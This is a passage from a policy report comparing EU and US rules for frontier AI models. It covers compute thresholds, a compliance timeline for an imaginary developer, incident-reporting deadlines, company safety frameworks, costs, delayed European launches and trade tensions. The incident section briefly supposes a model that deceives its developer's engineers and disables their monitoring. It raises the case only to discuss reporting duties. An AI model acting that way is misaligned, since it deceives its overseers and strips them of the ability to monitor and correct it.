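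David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he attacked a draft federal bill with that threshold. He said that Anthropic had written it and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point that the threshold will cover more companies over time, since compute that only a few could afford in 2023 gets cheaper every year. But a revenue test like California's would answer most of the objection by exempting start-ups from the expensive duties. Any revenue test would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

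The two camps disagree about what a compute threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as those models use more compute. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models grows about 4.3-fold a year. If the EU's threshold had grown at that rate since legislators agreed on 10^25 operations in December 2023, it would now be near 8 × 10^26, just below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold meant to cover every model that can do a certain amount of harm should instead fall, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability.

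The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. But the dangers legislators had in mind are a reason to lower it, since a model that can help with a biological weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. The Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 and readily accept rebuttals for older or weaker models, which would spare their developers while still covering efficient new models. If it instead raised the threshold to 10^26 and Congress adopted Anthropic's figure of 10^25, the EU would have the higher threshold and the US the lower one, the reverse of the current position.

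## What must a developer do to comply on both sides of the Atlantic?

A US developer can do most of its safety planning once and use it in California, New York and the EU. Incident reports, copyright and training data take separate work because the duties differ. The main risk of conflict is that the US government could restrict access to a model while the EU's AI Office demands it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published a framework written at least partly to meet these laws.

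### From training plan to release

Larkfield is an imaginary company in San Francisco with annual revenue of $2 billion. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and plans to train its first frontier model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the state threshold and 20 times the EU's. It expects the model to be very good at hacking. Under the rules as they stood in early December 2026, its calendar might look like this:

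- **1 October 2026:** Larkfield approves the training plan, so it now knows that the model will pass the EU threshold. It has two weeks to notify the European Commission and does so on 15 October.
- **12 October:** Training starts on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which need about 94 days at half their peak speed. California treats a company as a frontier developer from the moment it starts training such a model, so Larkfield publishes its state safety framework the same day.
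- **12 November:** Larkfield completes its EU framework. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows four weeks from notification for this, and five more working days to give the AI Office a copy.
- **1 January 2027:** New York's law takes effect, along with parts of Illinois's. Larkfield files its disclosures in both states.
- **14 January:** Training ends. Staff and outside evaluators test the model and find that it can break into well-defended networks without help.
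- **1 February:** Larkfield voluntarily gives the US government access.
- **3 March:** The 30 days are over, and a group of banks and power companies receives the model as "trusted partners".
- **14 April:** Larkfield releases the model to the public. It has sent its model report to the AI Office, appointed an EU representative, and published its training-data summary and state transparency report.

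The early access in March may bring several of these deadlines forward. Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. If one of the trusted partners is a Spanish bank, Larkfield's EU documents are probably due on 3 March.

California similarly requires a developer to publish its transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A power company that uses the model to find weaknesses in its own network is arguably doing neither, so the exception may not apply. The safest plan is for Larkfield to finish everything by 3 March, although it would then be announcing a dangerous model six weeks before the public release. It could at least redact details that would help attackers.

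The federal review could also complicate the EU model report. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that the model can disable a common type of power-grid controller, and classifies the finding. Larkfield would have to consider the finding when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but could not lawfully describe it to the AI Office. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the federal programme's confidentiality terms carefully before joining. Larkfield should ask in particular what it may share with other regulators.

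### An incident after release

On Monday 3 May 2027, Larkfield learns that criminals have used its model to destroy the control systems of a Dutch water company. Nobody is hurt, but the repairs will take months and cost €40 million.

The EU deadline depends on the type of harm. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Larkfield's first report is therefore due on Wednesday 5 May. Larkfield must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

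Larkfield might argue that the disruption was not "irreversible" because engineers could eventually replace the systems, which would give it 15 days to report instead of two. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. But two days is too short to argue the point at length, so the company would do better to report first and correct the details later. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is not sure, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that this will hold in practice.

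California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives it 72 hours, according to CSIS. But Larkfield may not have to report the Dutch attack to either state. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold in the states' definition of catastrophic risk, and criminals directed the attack themselves.

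Other incidents might have to be reported in the US but not in the EU. If the model deceived Larkfield's engineers and disabled their monitoring in a way that raised catastrophic risk, Larkfield would have to report it to California within 15 days and probably to New York within 72 hours. The EU might not require a report if no serious harm followed and the episode did not count as a cybersecurity breach. A company that applied the EU's rules everywhere could therefore miss a US deadline.

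OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a sensible way to handle differing incident-reporting rules. The company has one internal response plan with a broad definition of a safety incident, and staff investigate everything that meets it. They then check each case against the reporting rules of each law. An engineer who notices something strange therefore does not need to know how EU law defines "irreversible".

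### The duties compared

The federal column covers only the voluntary framework. The last column shows how much of the work Larkfield can reuse.

| Duty | EU | US states | US federal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Published in California and New York, and in Illinois from 2028 | None | Same work reused |
| Model report | Sent to the AI Office by release | Transparency report published by release in California | None | Same work reused |
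| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | California: 15 days or 24 hours. New York: 72 hours | None | Extra work |
| Regulator's access | The Commission can demand it | None | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Possible conflict |
| External evaluation | Normally required | Company describes its use of assessors. Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Government tests | Extra work |
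| Copyright and training data | Copyright policy and public summary | Public summary in California, under a separate law | None | Extra work |
| Whistleblowers | Protected under an EU directive | Protected in California and Illinois | None | Same work reused |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None | Extra work (separate legal review) |

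Larkfield can use the same evidence in its EU and California model reports, but it needs two versions. The version for the EU's AI Office includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which a company would be unlikely to publish if they showed working attacks. California's version is public and can be much shorter. Larkfield must also keep safety and risk-management records for at least ten years and incident reports for at least five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

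The Code's and Illinois's requirements for outside evaluation overlap less than they seem to. An evaluator under the Code tests the model, whereas an Illinois auditor will check the company's compliance. Larkfield could hire one firm for both jobs if it found one with enough skill in hacking and auditing, but the firm would have to do two separate pieces of work.

The copyright policy the EU requires would be mostly new work for Larkfield, because no US law in the table requires a developer to respect European opt-outs. For the EU's training-data summary, Larkfield could reuse some of the high-level description that California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish. It would still have to complete the EU's template, including the list of scraped domains.

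The whistleblower rules are easier to combine. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* explains that the EU directive calls for internal and external reporting channels and strong protection against retaliation, and that it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. One anonymous internal channel, open to all staff, could satisfy both systems, so Larkfield would have little reason to limit it to the safety staff whom California's law protects.

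The US might ban exports of Larkfield's model while the Commission is demanding access to it. To prepare, Larkfield could ask the Commerce Department whether giving the AI Office access would need an export licence, and keep a list of US citizens qualified to test the model for the Commission. Wilson Sonsini, which advises technology companies, recommends deciding beforehand who handles requests for information or access and who checks the answers, because a wrong or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

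### How companies combine the rules

OpenAI takes the most direct approach of the three companies. Its framework, published in May 2026, serves as both the full framework that California requires and the public summary of the longer framework that the Code requires. OpenAI defines "systemic risk" to cover both laws' concepts, including the EU's category of harmful manipulation and California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. It also uses one report on each model to meet both laws.

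OpenAI does treat the two jurisdictions differently in several ways:

- **Responsible company:** OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there.
- **Updates to model reports:** For models under the AI Act, OpenAI updates the report if something materially undermines its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.
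- **Changes to the framework:** OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days, as California requires, but applies this to the whole document.

OpenAI's framework is less convincing on two points where the Code requires more than California does. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". It argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release. The Code also normally requires outside evaluation, while OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The unredacted version that the AI Office receives may be firmer on both points.

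Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its voluntary policy. In December 2025, it introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed the risks of hacking, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code requires developers to cover but California's law does not. This suggests that the company is using one framework for both, although it describes the framework's purpose less specifically than OpenAI describes that of its own document.

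Both companies keep a second, voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. California can penalise a large developer that does not follow its published compliance framework, so a company that put its most ambitious promises there would risk a penalty for missing them. The voluntary policy protects the public less, because the company can weaken it more easily. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this protection is strongest for commitments in the compliance framework.

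xAI shows how a company can move from one law to the other. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with SB 53. xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June with a version that follows the safety chapter of the EU's Code, including all four compulsory risks, and refers to US state law only under the general heading of "applicable laws". xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

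Several sentences in xAI's new framework are almost identical to ones OpenAI published a month earlier. Both companies say, for example, that they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out most of those tiers in its document, but xAI defines none, so a reader cannot tell which abilities would lead xAI to delay a model. The problem is the missing definitions rather than the shared wording, which a common standard would even encourage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the same weakness more widely. It reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

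Meta refused to sign the Code, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* fits California's law more closely. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not manipulation. It provides for reports to authorities on the risks of internal use, and its planned whistleblower protocol uses wording close to SB 53's. Meta must still satisfy the AI Act, so it will need to show the Commission separately how it manages other systemic risks.

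Larkfield could begin with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. Putting the Code first makes sense because it is more demanding, and removing an EU requirement from a California document is easier than adding one later.

Bowen and Lölfing are more pessimistic. In *Patchwork vs Framework*, they argue that a single compliance process cannot satisfy both systems and that companies need parallel tracks with shared inputs. Their main reason is that the EU requires conformity assessment before a product goes on sale, while US states mostly act afterwards. This argument is strong for a company that sells medical or hiring software but much weaker for Larkfield, because the EU does not require conformity assessment for the model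 itself.

### What compliance costs

Compliance estimates for the model rules are scarce and rough. The Commerce Department expected Biden's proposed reporting rule to take each company about 330 hours a year, but the rule did not require any tests. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several AI models to estimate the work of complying with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly half to one and a half years' work for one person. AI models are a weak source for such estimates, and the state has since rewritten the law.

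Neither figure includes the EU's more demanding duties. If Larkfield employed 20 people full-time to handle compliance in both places, at $400,000 a year each, it would spend $8 million a year. Renting the chips for its training run at $2 an hour each would cost about $225 million, so a year of compliance would add less than 4%. This estimate rests on assumptions, and a large trial of whether the model helps novices make weapons could raise the total. But companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing much of the testing before the laws took effect, so that part is not a cost of regulation.

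The much larger figures in debates about the AI Act usually concern high-risk uses, such as hiring software. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced the best-known study in 2021, and the Commission paid for it. The researchers divided the proposed requirements into tasks and multiplied the estimated time for each by labour costs. They estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up.

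The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, used the 17% figure that year to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Their objection is convincing, because a cost that applies to a small share of systems cannot be applied to all AI spending.

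Both estimates also predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so neither includes their cost. Larkfield would face the high-risk costs only if it also sold a high-risk product, and not before December 2027.

### What passes to firms that build on the model

Suppose a software company in Munich uses Larkfield's model in a tool that helps hospitals find security flaws. Larkfield must give the company enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The company does not have to evaluate the model for weapons risks or write a safety framework, unless it retrains the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one.

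It does have duties for its own product. If the tool includes a chatbot, the company has had to tell users since 2 August 2026 that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that offers a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable way. Wilson Sonsini notes that companies had until 2 December to add these marks to systems already on sale before August.

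Once the high-risk rules apply, one accident could also require reports from two companies. The maker of a high-risk system reports to a national authority, and the developer of the model inside it reports to the AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents in high-risk systems covers only the system maker's report. Larkfield may have only two days to report after it learns that its model was involved, so its contract with customers should require them to tell it quickly when something goes wrong.

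The state laws put few duties on firms that only use a model. In the US, more of the pressure on these firms comes from government contracts, and they can pass it on to the developer. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes an Energy Department contract clause on "unbiased" AI that binds subcontractors at every level. Because falsely certifying compliance can bring heavy liability under the False Claims Act, contractors have good reason to demand similar promises from their AI suppliers. Larkfield might have to cooperate with audits or report incidents to a customer even if it had never signed a government contract.

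Tillipman expects federal testing of frontier models to spread in this way too. An agency could give a higher score to bids that use a tested model, and later accept no others. Executive Order 14409 does not require agencies to do this, but the government's security programme for cloud services developed similarly, beginning as guidance and becoming a practical condition of selling those services to federal agencies. Larkfield could lawfully refuse the government access on 1 February, but if its customers sell to the government, it may lose some of them.

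## Who gains and who loses commercially from the difference?

European users have had to wait for some AI products, although delays to models have become rarer. Most of those delays were due to data-protection law, while Apple's new Siri is missing from European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms. There is no strong evidence that the AI Act has delayed a model. Large US developers can bear the cost of EU rules more easily than European ones, but Europe's weakness in frontier models is due more to its shortage of capital and computing power. Washington's export order of June 2026 gave European customers a reason to look for alternatives, but there is little sign yet that many have left.

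### How different rules could shift the market

The fixed costs of compliance take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The imaginary developer in the previous section would spend about $8 million a year, or 0.4% of its $2 billion revenue. For a company with $50 million in revenue, the same cost would be 16%. But few companies that small train models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so most are exempt from the expensive safety duties.

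A company that isn't sure whether a product is legal in the EU can launch it in the US first. It loses some European sales, its European rivals get more time, and European businesses have to wait for the product. Legal uncertainty can also put off investors, who may prefer a start-up they know can legally sell its product.

Clear rules might increase sales. A hospital may be more willing to buy a tool if the developer of the underlying model has to document the model's limits and report accidents. US developers that follow the same rules would share this benefit.

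The AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so it doesn't directly favour American or European developers there. But OpenAI can earn money in the US while it works out how to comply in Europe, whereas Mistral AI, the leading French developer, depends much more on European customers and can't easily delay selling to them.

| | Fixed costs | Late launches | Legal uncertainty | Trust |
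|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leaders | Small share of revenue | Lose some European sales | Can afford large legal teams | Gain if buyers value documentation |
| Mistral and other European developers | Larger share of revenue | Face less competition for a while | May deter investors | Gain if buyers prefer a local supplier |
| Open-weight developers | Low, unless the model has systemic risk | Cannot easily keep downloads out of Europe | Unclear who answers for modified copies | Gain if buyers want to inspect the model |
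| European business users | Pay indirectly, through prices | Wait for better tools | Must check their suppliers | Know more about what they buy |

Mistral seems to have expected little benefit from trust. In July 2025, it joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. But it signed the Code of Practice the same month, so it evidently found the rules tolerable.

### Which models and products came late?

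The best data on model delays come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance. The paper covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

That makes about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, roughly matching the 68 that the researchers tried to explain. They tentatively attributed 56 of these to regulation, mainly data-protection law, and found other causes for nine, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

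The British figures support the emphasis on data protection. The UK's data-protection law is much like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies there, and companies still held back 7% of their releases. GovAI attributes the higher EU figure to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators being slow to explain how the law applies to training. Still, 56 may be too high, because the researchers had to rely on public sources and a company would probably rather blame a regulator than admit its product wasn't ready.

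Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model. The only such delay GovAI found in the EU was in 2024, when the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software companies could use the model through its API from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the other companies. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models.

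The table adds some well-known products, using launch dates from Markeviciute (2025), in *Consumer waiting game*, where she gives them.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Main law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | None clearly |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025 | Several at once |
| Meta's multimodal Llama 3 models | 2024 | Withheld | GDPR, with the DMA and AI Act also cited |
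| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | DMA |
| Sora (OpenAI's video model) | December 2024 | February 2025 | None clearly |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | 2026, with iOS 27 | No date | DMA |

The Llama case affected European developers directly, because Meta released these models for other companies to download and build on. ActuIA, a French AI news site, says Meta chose to suspend the European launch rather than face three EU laws at once. Meta could not stop people from copying the files, so it used the licence to withhold rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. A German start-up therefore could not lawfully build a product on a multimodal model, even though it could see the model online.

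The AI Act is a poor explanation for the earlier delays. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) wrote in November 2024 that the Act had been cited as the reason for a delay by OpenAI, but none of the Act's duties applied until the following February, though a company might have been preparing for them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but the model duties applied for only the last ten months of its data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The data therefore can't show whether the threat of fines has changed anything since August 2026.

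Many European policymakers suspected that US companies were delaying launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The companies said they were being prudent. The trend fits the companies' account a little better, because delays became less common as regulators explained the rules and the companies' compliance teams matured. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that was delayed in the EU. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access.

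In July 2026, the European Parliament was also considering changes that would make data-protection rules easier for AI developers to work with. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, warns that the EU's copyright review could have the opposite effect if it leads to rigid rules.

### The dispute over Siri AI

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would not offer Siri AI, its new assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. EU users would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to all these devices, but the DMA's duties for Apple's operating systems cover only the iPhone and iPad. The DMA is therefore by far the most likely legal cause.

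The DMA requires Apple to give other companies' products the same access to the iPhone's features as its own. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that this would let rival assistants read messages, buy things and act inside any app without enough protection. It proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing this system over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

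Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described the plan as a request for an 18-month exemption. He said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching and called EU law "non-negotiable" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

Apple's security concern is reasonable, since researchers have shown that an attacker could hijack an AI system to steal personal data. But 18 months is a long head start in a new market, and people who get used to one assistant may not switch later. The Commission's claim that the decision was Apple's alone is true only in a narrow sense, because the Commission had rejected the terms on which Apple was willing to launch.

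Commissioner Henna Virkkunen and Apple's Tim Cook discussed the matter by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the launch was still blocked. In October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best case, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). Van Genabith, who writes for a German Apple site, sees the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission.

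Apple's and Google's American rivals would be among the companies that gain most from equal access to phones. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* describes proceedings to give other companies' AI agents the same access to Android as Google's Gemini has, and to let AI chatbots obtain anonymised Google search data. OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from both, as could Mistral.

There is little evidence of such benefits so far. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, found few economic figures in the Commission's 83-page review of the law. The review reported that daily use of the Firefox browser on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France, and that Aloha, a small browser, had gained 250% more new users. Those gains came after iPhone owners got a screen that let them choose their browser, which is a much simpler change than letting another company's assistant control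 the phone.

### What the GDPR did to firms

The GDPR has been in force since May 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. Their results are relevant to AI because the law applies to models trained on personal data and is a precedent for how companies respond to a broad EU digital law.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

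In their explanation, developers launch an app only if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of making it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced revenue from targeted advertising, so fewer apps were worth launching. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they abandoned would have been hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

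In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied that much of the drop came from Google removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar collapse. It lost about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and about 10% in the quarters afterwards, as part of a decline that had begun in 2016. The first study also had no control group, since the GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is.

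This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it doesn't show that the GDPR had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures could understate the effect, because they omit developers who had gone out of business, or overstate it, because people may blame a new law for decisions they would have made anyway.

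A better-designed study, by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues, used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR. The EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to the US firms. The researchers calculated that this was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data. Legislators wanted some of this reduction, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need.

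Some evidence suggests the law also helped the largest companies, at least briefly. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, such as providers of advertising and analytics tools, and mostly kept the big ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. The overall effect faded within the year, though it lasted in advertising. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of GDPR studies, names Facebook and Google among the main beneficiaries.

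The app results don't apply well to frontier models. An app may cost a few thousand euros to make, so a modest legal bill can determine whether anyone builds it. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions, and compliance adds a few percent. The results are more relevant to small companies that build products on models because, like app developers, they try many cheap products without knowing which will succeed. But the AI Act's model rules impose few duties on these companies, and the stricter rules for high-risk products don't apply until December 2027.

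The result on concentration probably transfers better. A bank worried about the AI Act may choose Google over a small developer simply because Google has more lawyers and can promise to cover the bank's losses. The 20% increase in the cost of data is also relevant to developers that train on personal data, but applying the number directly would be a mistake because most of the firms in that study were not training AI models.

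### Why does Europe have so few frontier developers?

The gap opened before the EU adopted strict rules for AI, which suggests that regulation is not the main reason for it. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and the Act's rules for models began to apply only in August 2025. The GDPR is older and could have contributed. Jian Jia and colleagues found that after it took effect, venture funding for EU technology start-ups fell relative to funding for American ones, especially for young companies that relied on data.

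Capital is a better explanation. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a very large sum for a European start-up. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Mistral's funding round would have paid for less than two months of that contract. The same commentary puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and notes that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

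Europe also hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute, according to CFG, a Brussels think tank, although the EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy. Energy is part of the reason. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that industrial electricity cost two to three times as much in the EU as in the US, and getting planning permission and a grid connection for a data centre can also take years.

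The European market is divided in ways that have little to do with AI law. A start-up selling across the EU faces many languages, 27 systems of company and insolvency law, and different rules for public contracts. Pension funds and other large investors still operate mostly within national borders, which is why CFG puts a unified capital market among its most urgent recommendations.

Differences in money and computing power fit the pattern of where leading AI developers emerge much better than differences in the strictness of AI law. The UK left the EU before the AI Act existed and has no similar law, but its best-known frontier laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Canada and Japan also had lighter rules and strong researchers but did not produce a rival to OpenAI. China has both strong developers and binding rules on generative AI.

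These causes can reinforce each other, since investors worried about EU rules may put less money into European developers. But even if the EU repealed the AI Act's model rules tomorrow, Mistral would still have far less capital than OpenAI.

### Tariffs and digital rules

US governments have long complained that EU digital laws fall mainly on American companies. The Commission answers that the DMA applies based on a company's turnover and number of users, and that it also covers the Dutch company Booking.com and the Chinese company ByteDance. Most of the companies it covers are still American, because most of the largest platforms are.

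The two sides tried to settle their wider trade dispute in a joint statement on 21 August 2025. The US agreed to limit tariffs on most EU goods to 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement did not name the AI Act, the DMA or the Digital Services Act, so each side could interpret the promise as it liked. Four days later, President Trump threatened further tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies.

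Trump's most obvious legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative investigate unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden US commerce, and respond with tariffs or restrictions on services. Trump threatened to use it in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. That December, the Trade Representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the US.

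Control Risks, a consultancy, reports that Washington also threatened visa sanctions against former EU officials. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the American tactics "blackmail". The Commission calls changing its digital laws or pausing their enforcement "a red line" in trade talks.

US pressure also targeted the AI Act's model rules, but to a lesser extent. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission still published the Code three months later. The best-known tariff threats concerned platform laws, digital taxes and fines on companies such as Google. The model rules could become a bigger target if the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act.

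The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI is weak evidence that American pressure worked. The US government presumably welcomed the delay, but European companies had also asked for one, and the delay did not cover the duties for AI models, which matter most to the leading US developers.

Companies with no part in the dispute would bear much of the cost of a trade war. If the US imposed tariffs in response to an EU fine on an AI developer, German carmakers and Italian food producers could lose sales. US restrictions on Mistral would hurt one of the few European companies that could otherwise benefit from demand for a local supplier.

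### Europe's turn to AI sovereignty

The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 turned European dependence on American AI into an election issue. AI Frontiers reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Politicians as far apart politically as Attal and Geert Wilders, the Dutch nationalist, called for AI sovereignty, the ability to use advanced AI without another government's permission. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks.

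The Commission was already working slowly on the problem. According to HSF Kramer, it had planned to present a technology sovereignty package on 15 April, with a Cloud and AI Development Act, a revised Chips Act and a strategy for open-source software. In June, AI Frontiers still criticised repeated delays to the cloud law and reduced plans for AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres).

The plans had grown again by November, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The €30 billion is a planned total, and governments have not necessarily committed all of it. Even if Europe spends it in full, it is little more than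 a quarter of Meta's capital spending for one year.

The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). That is triple CFG's figure, so Europe would have to build much faster than the US and China for several years.

More data centres alone would not make Europe independent, because the most advanced AI chips are American designs and Washington can restrict their export, as it restricted Anthropic's models. In the August 2025 joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. AI Frontiers therefore argues only that computing capacity would give Europe bargaining power. US developers are short of capacity, and a developer that ran its models and earned a lot of money in Europe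 would have a strong reason to lobby against the next ban.

It is harder to tell whether US companies have lost customers because of the June order. The ban was brief, and AI Frontiers judged that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do most of the work European businesses needed. It also noted that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services, so few urgently needed to replace them.

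A customer can respond by making its software work with a second supplier while staying with the first. This is fairly easy for a company that uses models through an API, and US developers would see slower growth rather than cancelled contracts. The best protection is a model whose weights the company has already downloaded, because no government can switch it off remotely.

Mistral should gain some of the business that US developers lose through Washington's unpredictability, since it is European and publishes the weights of some of its models. But many businesses choose by price and performance, and AI Frontiers reports that they often prefer cheap Chinese models to American ones, so part of that business may go to Chinese developers.

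## Are the world's rules fragmenting, and how much harm would that do?

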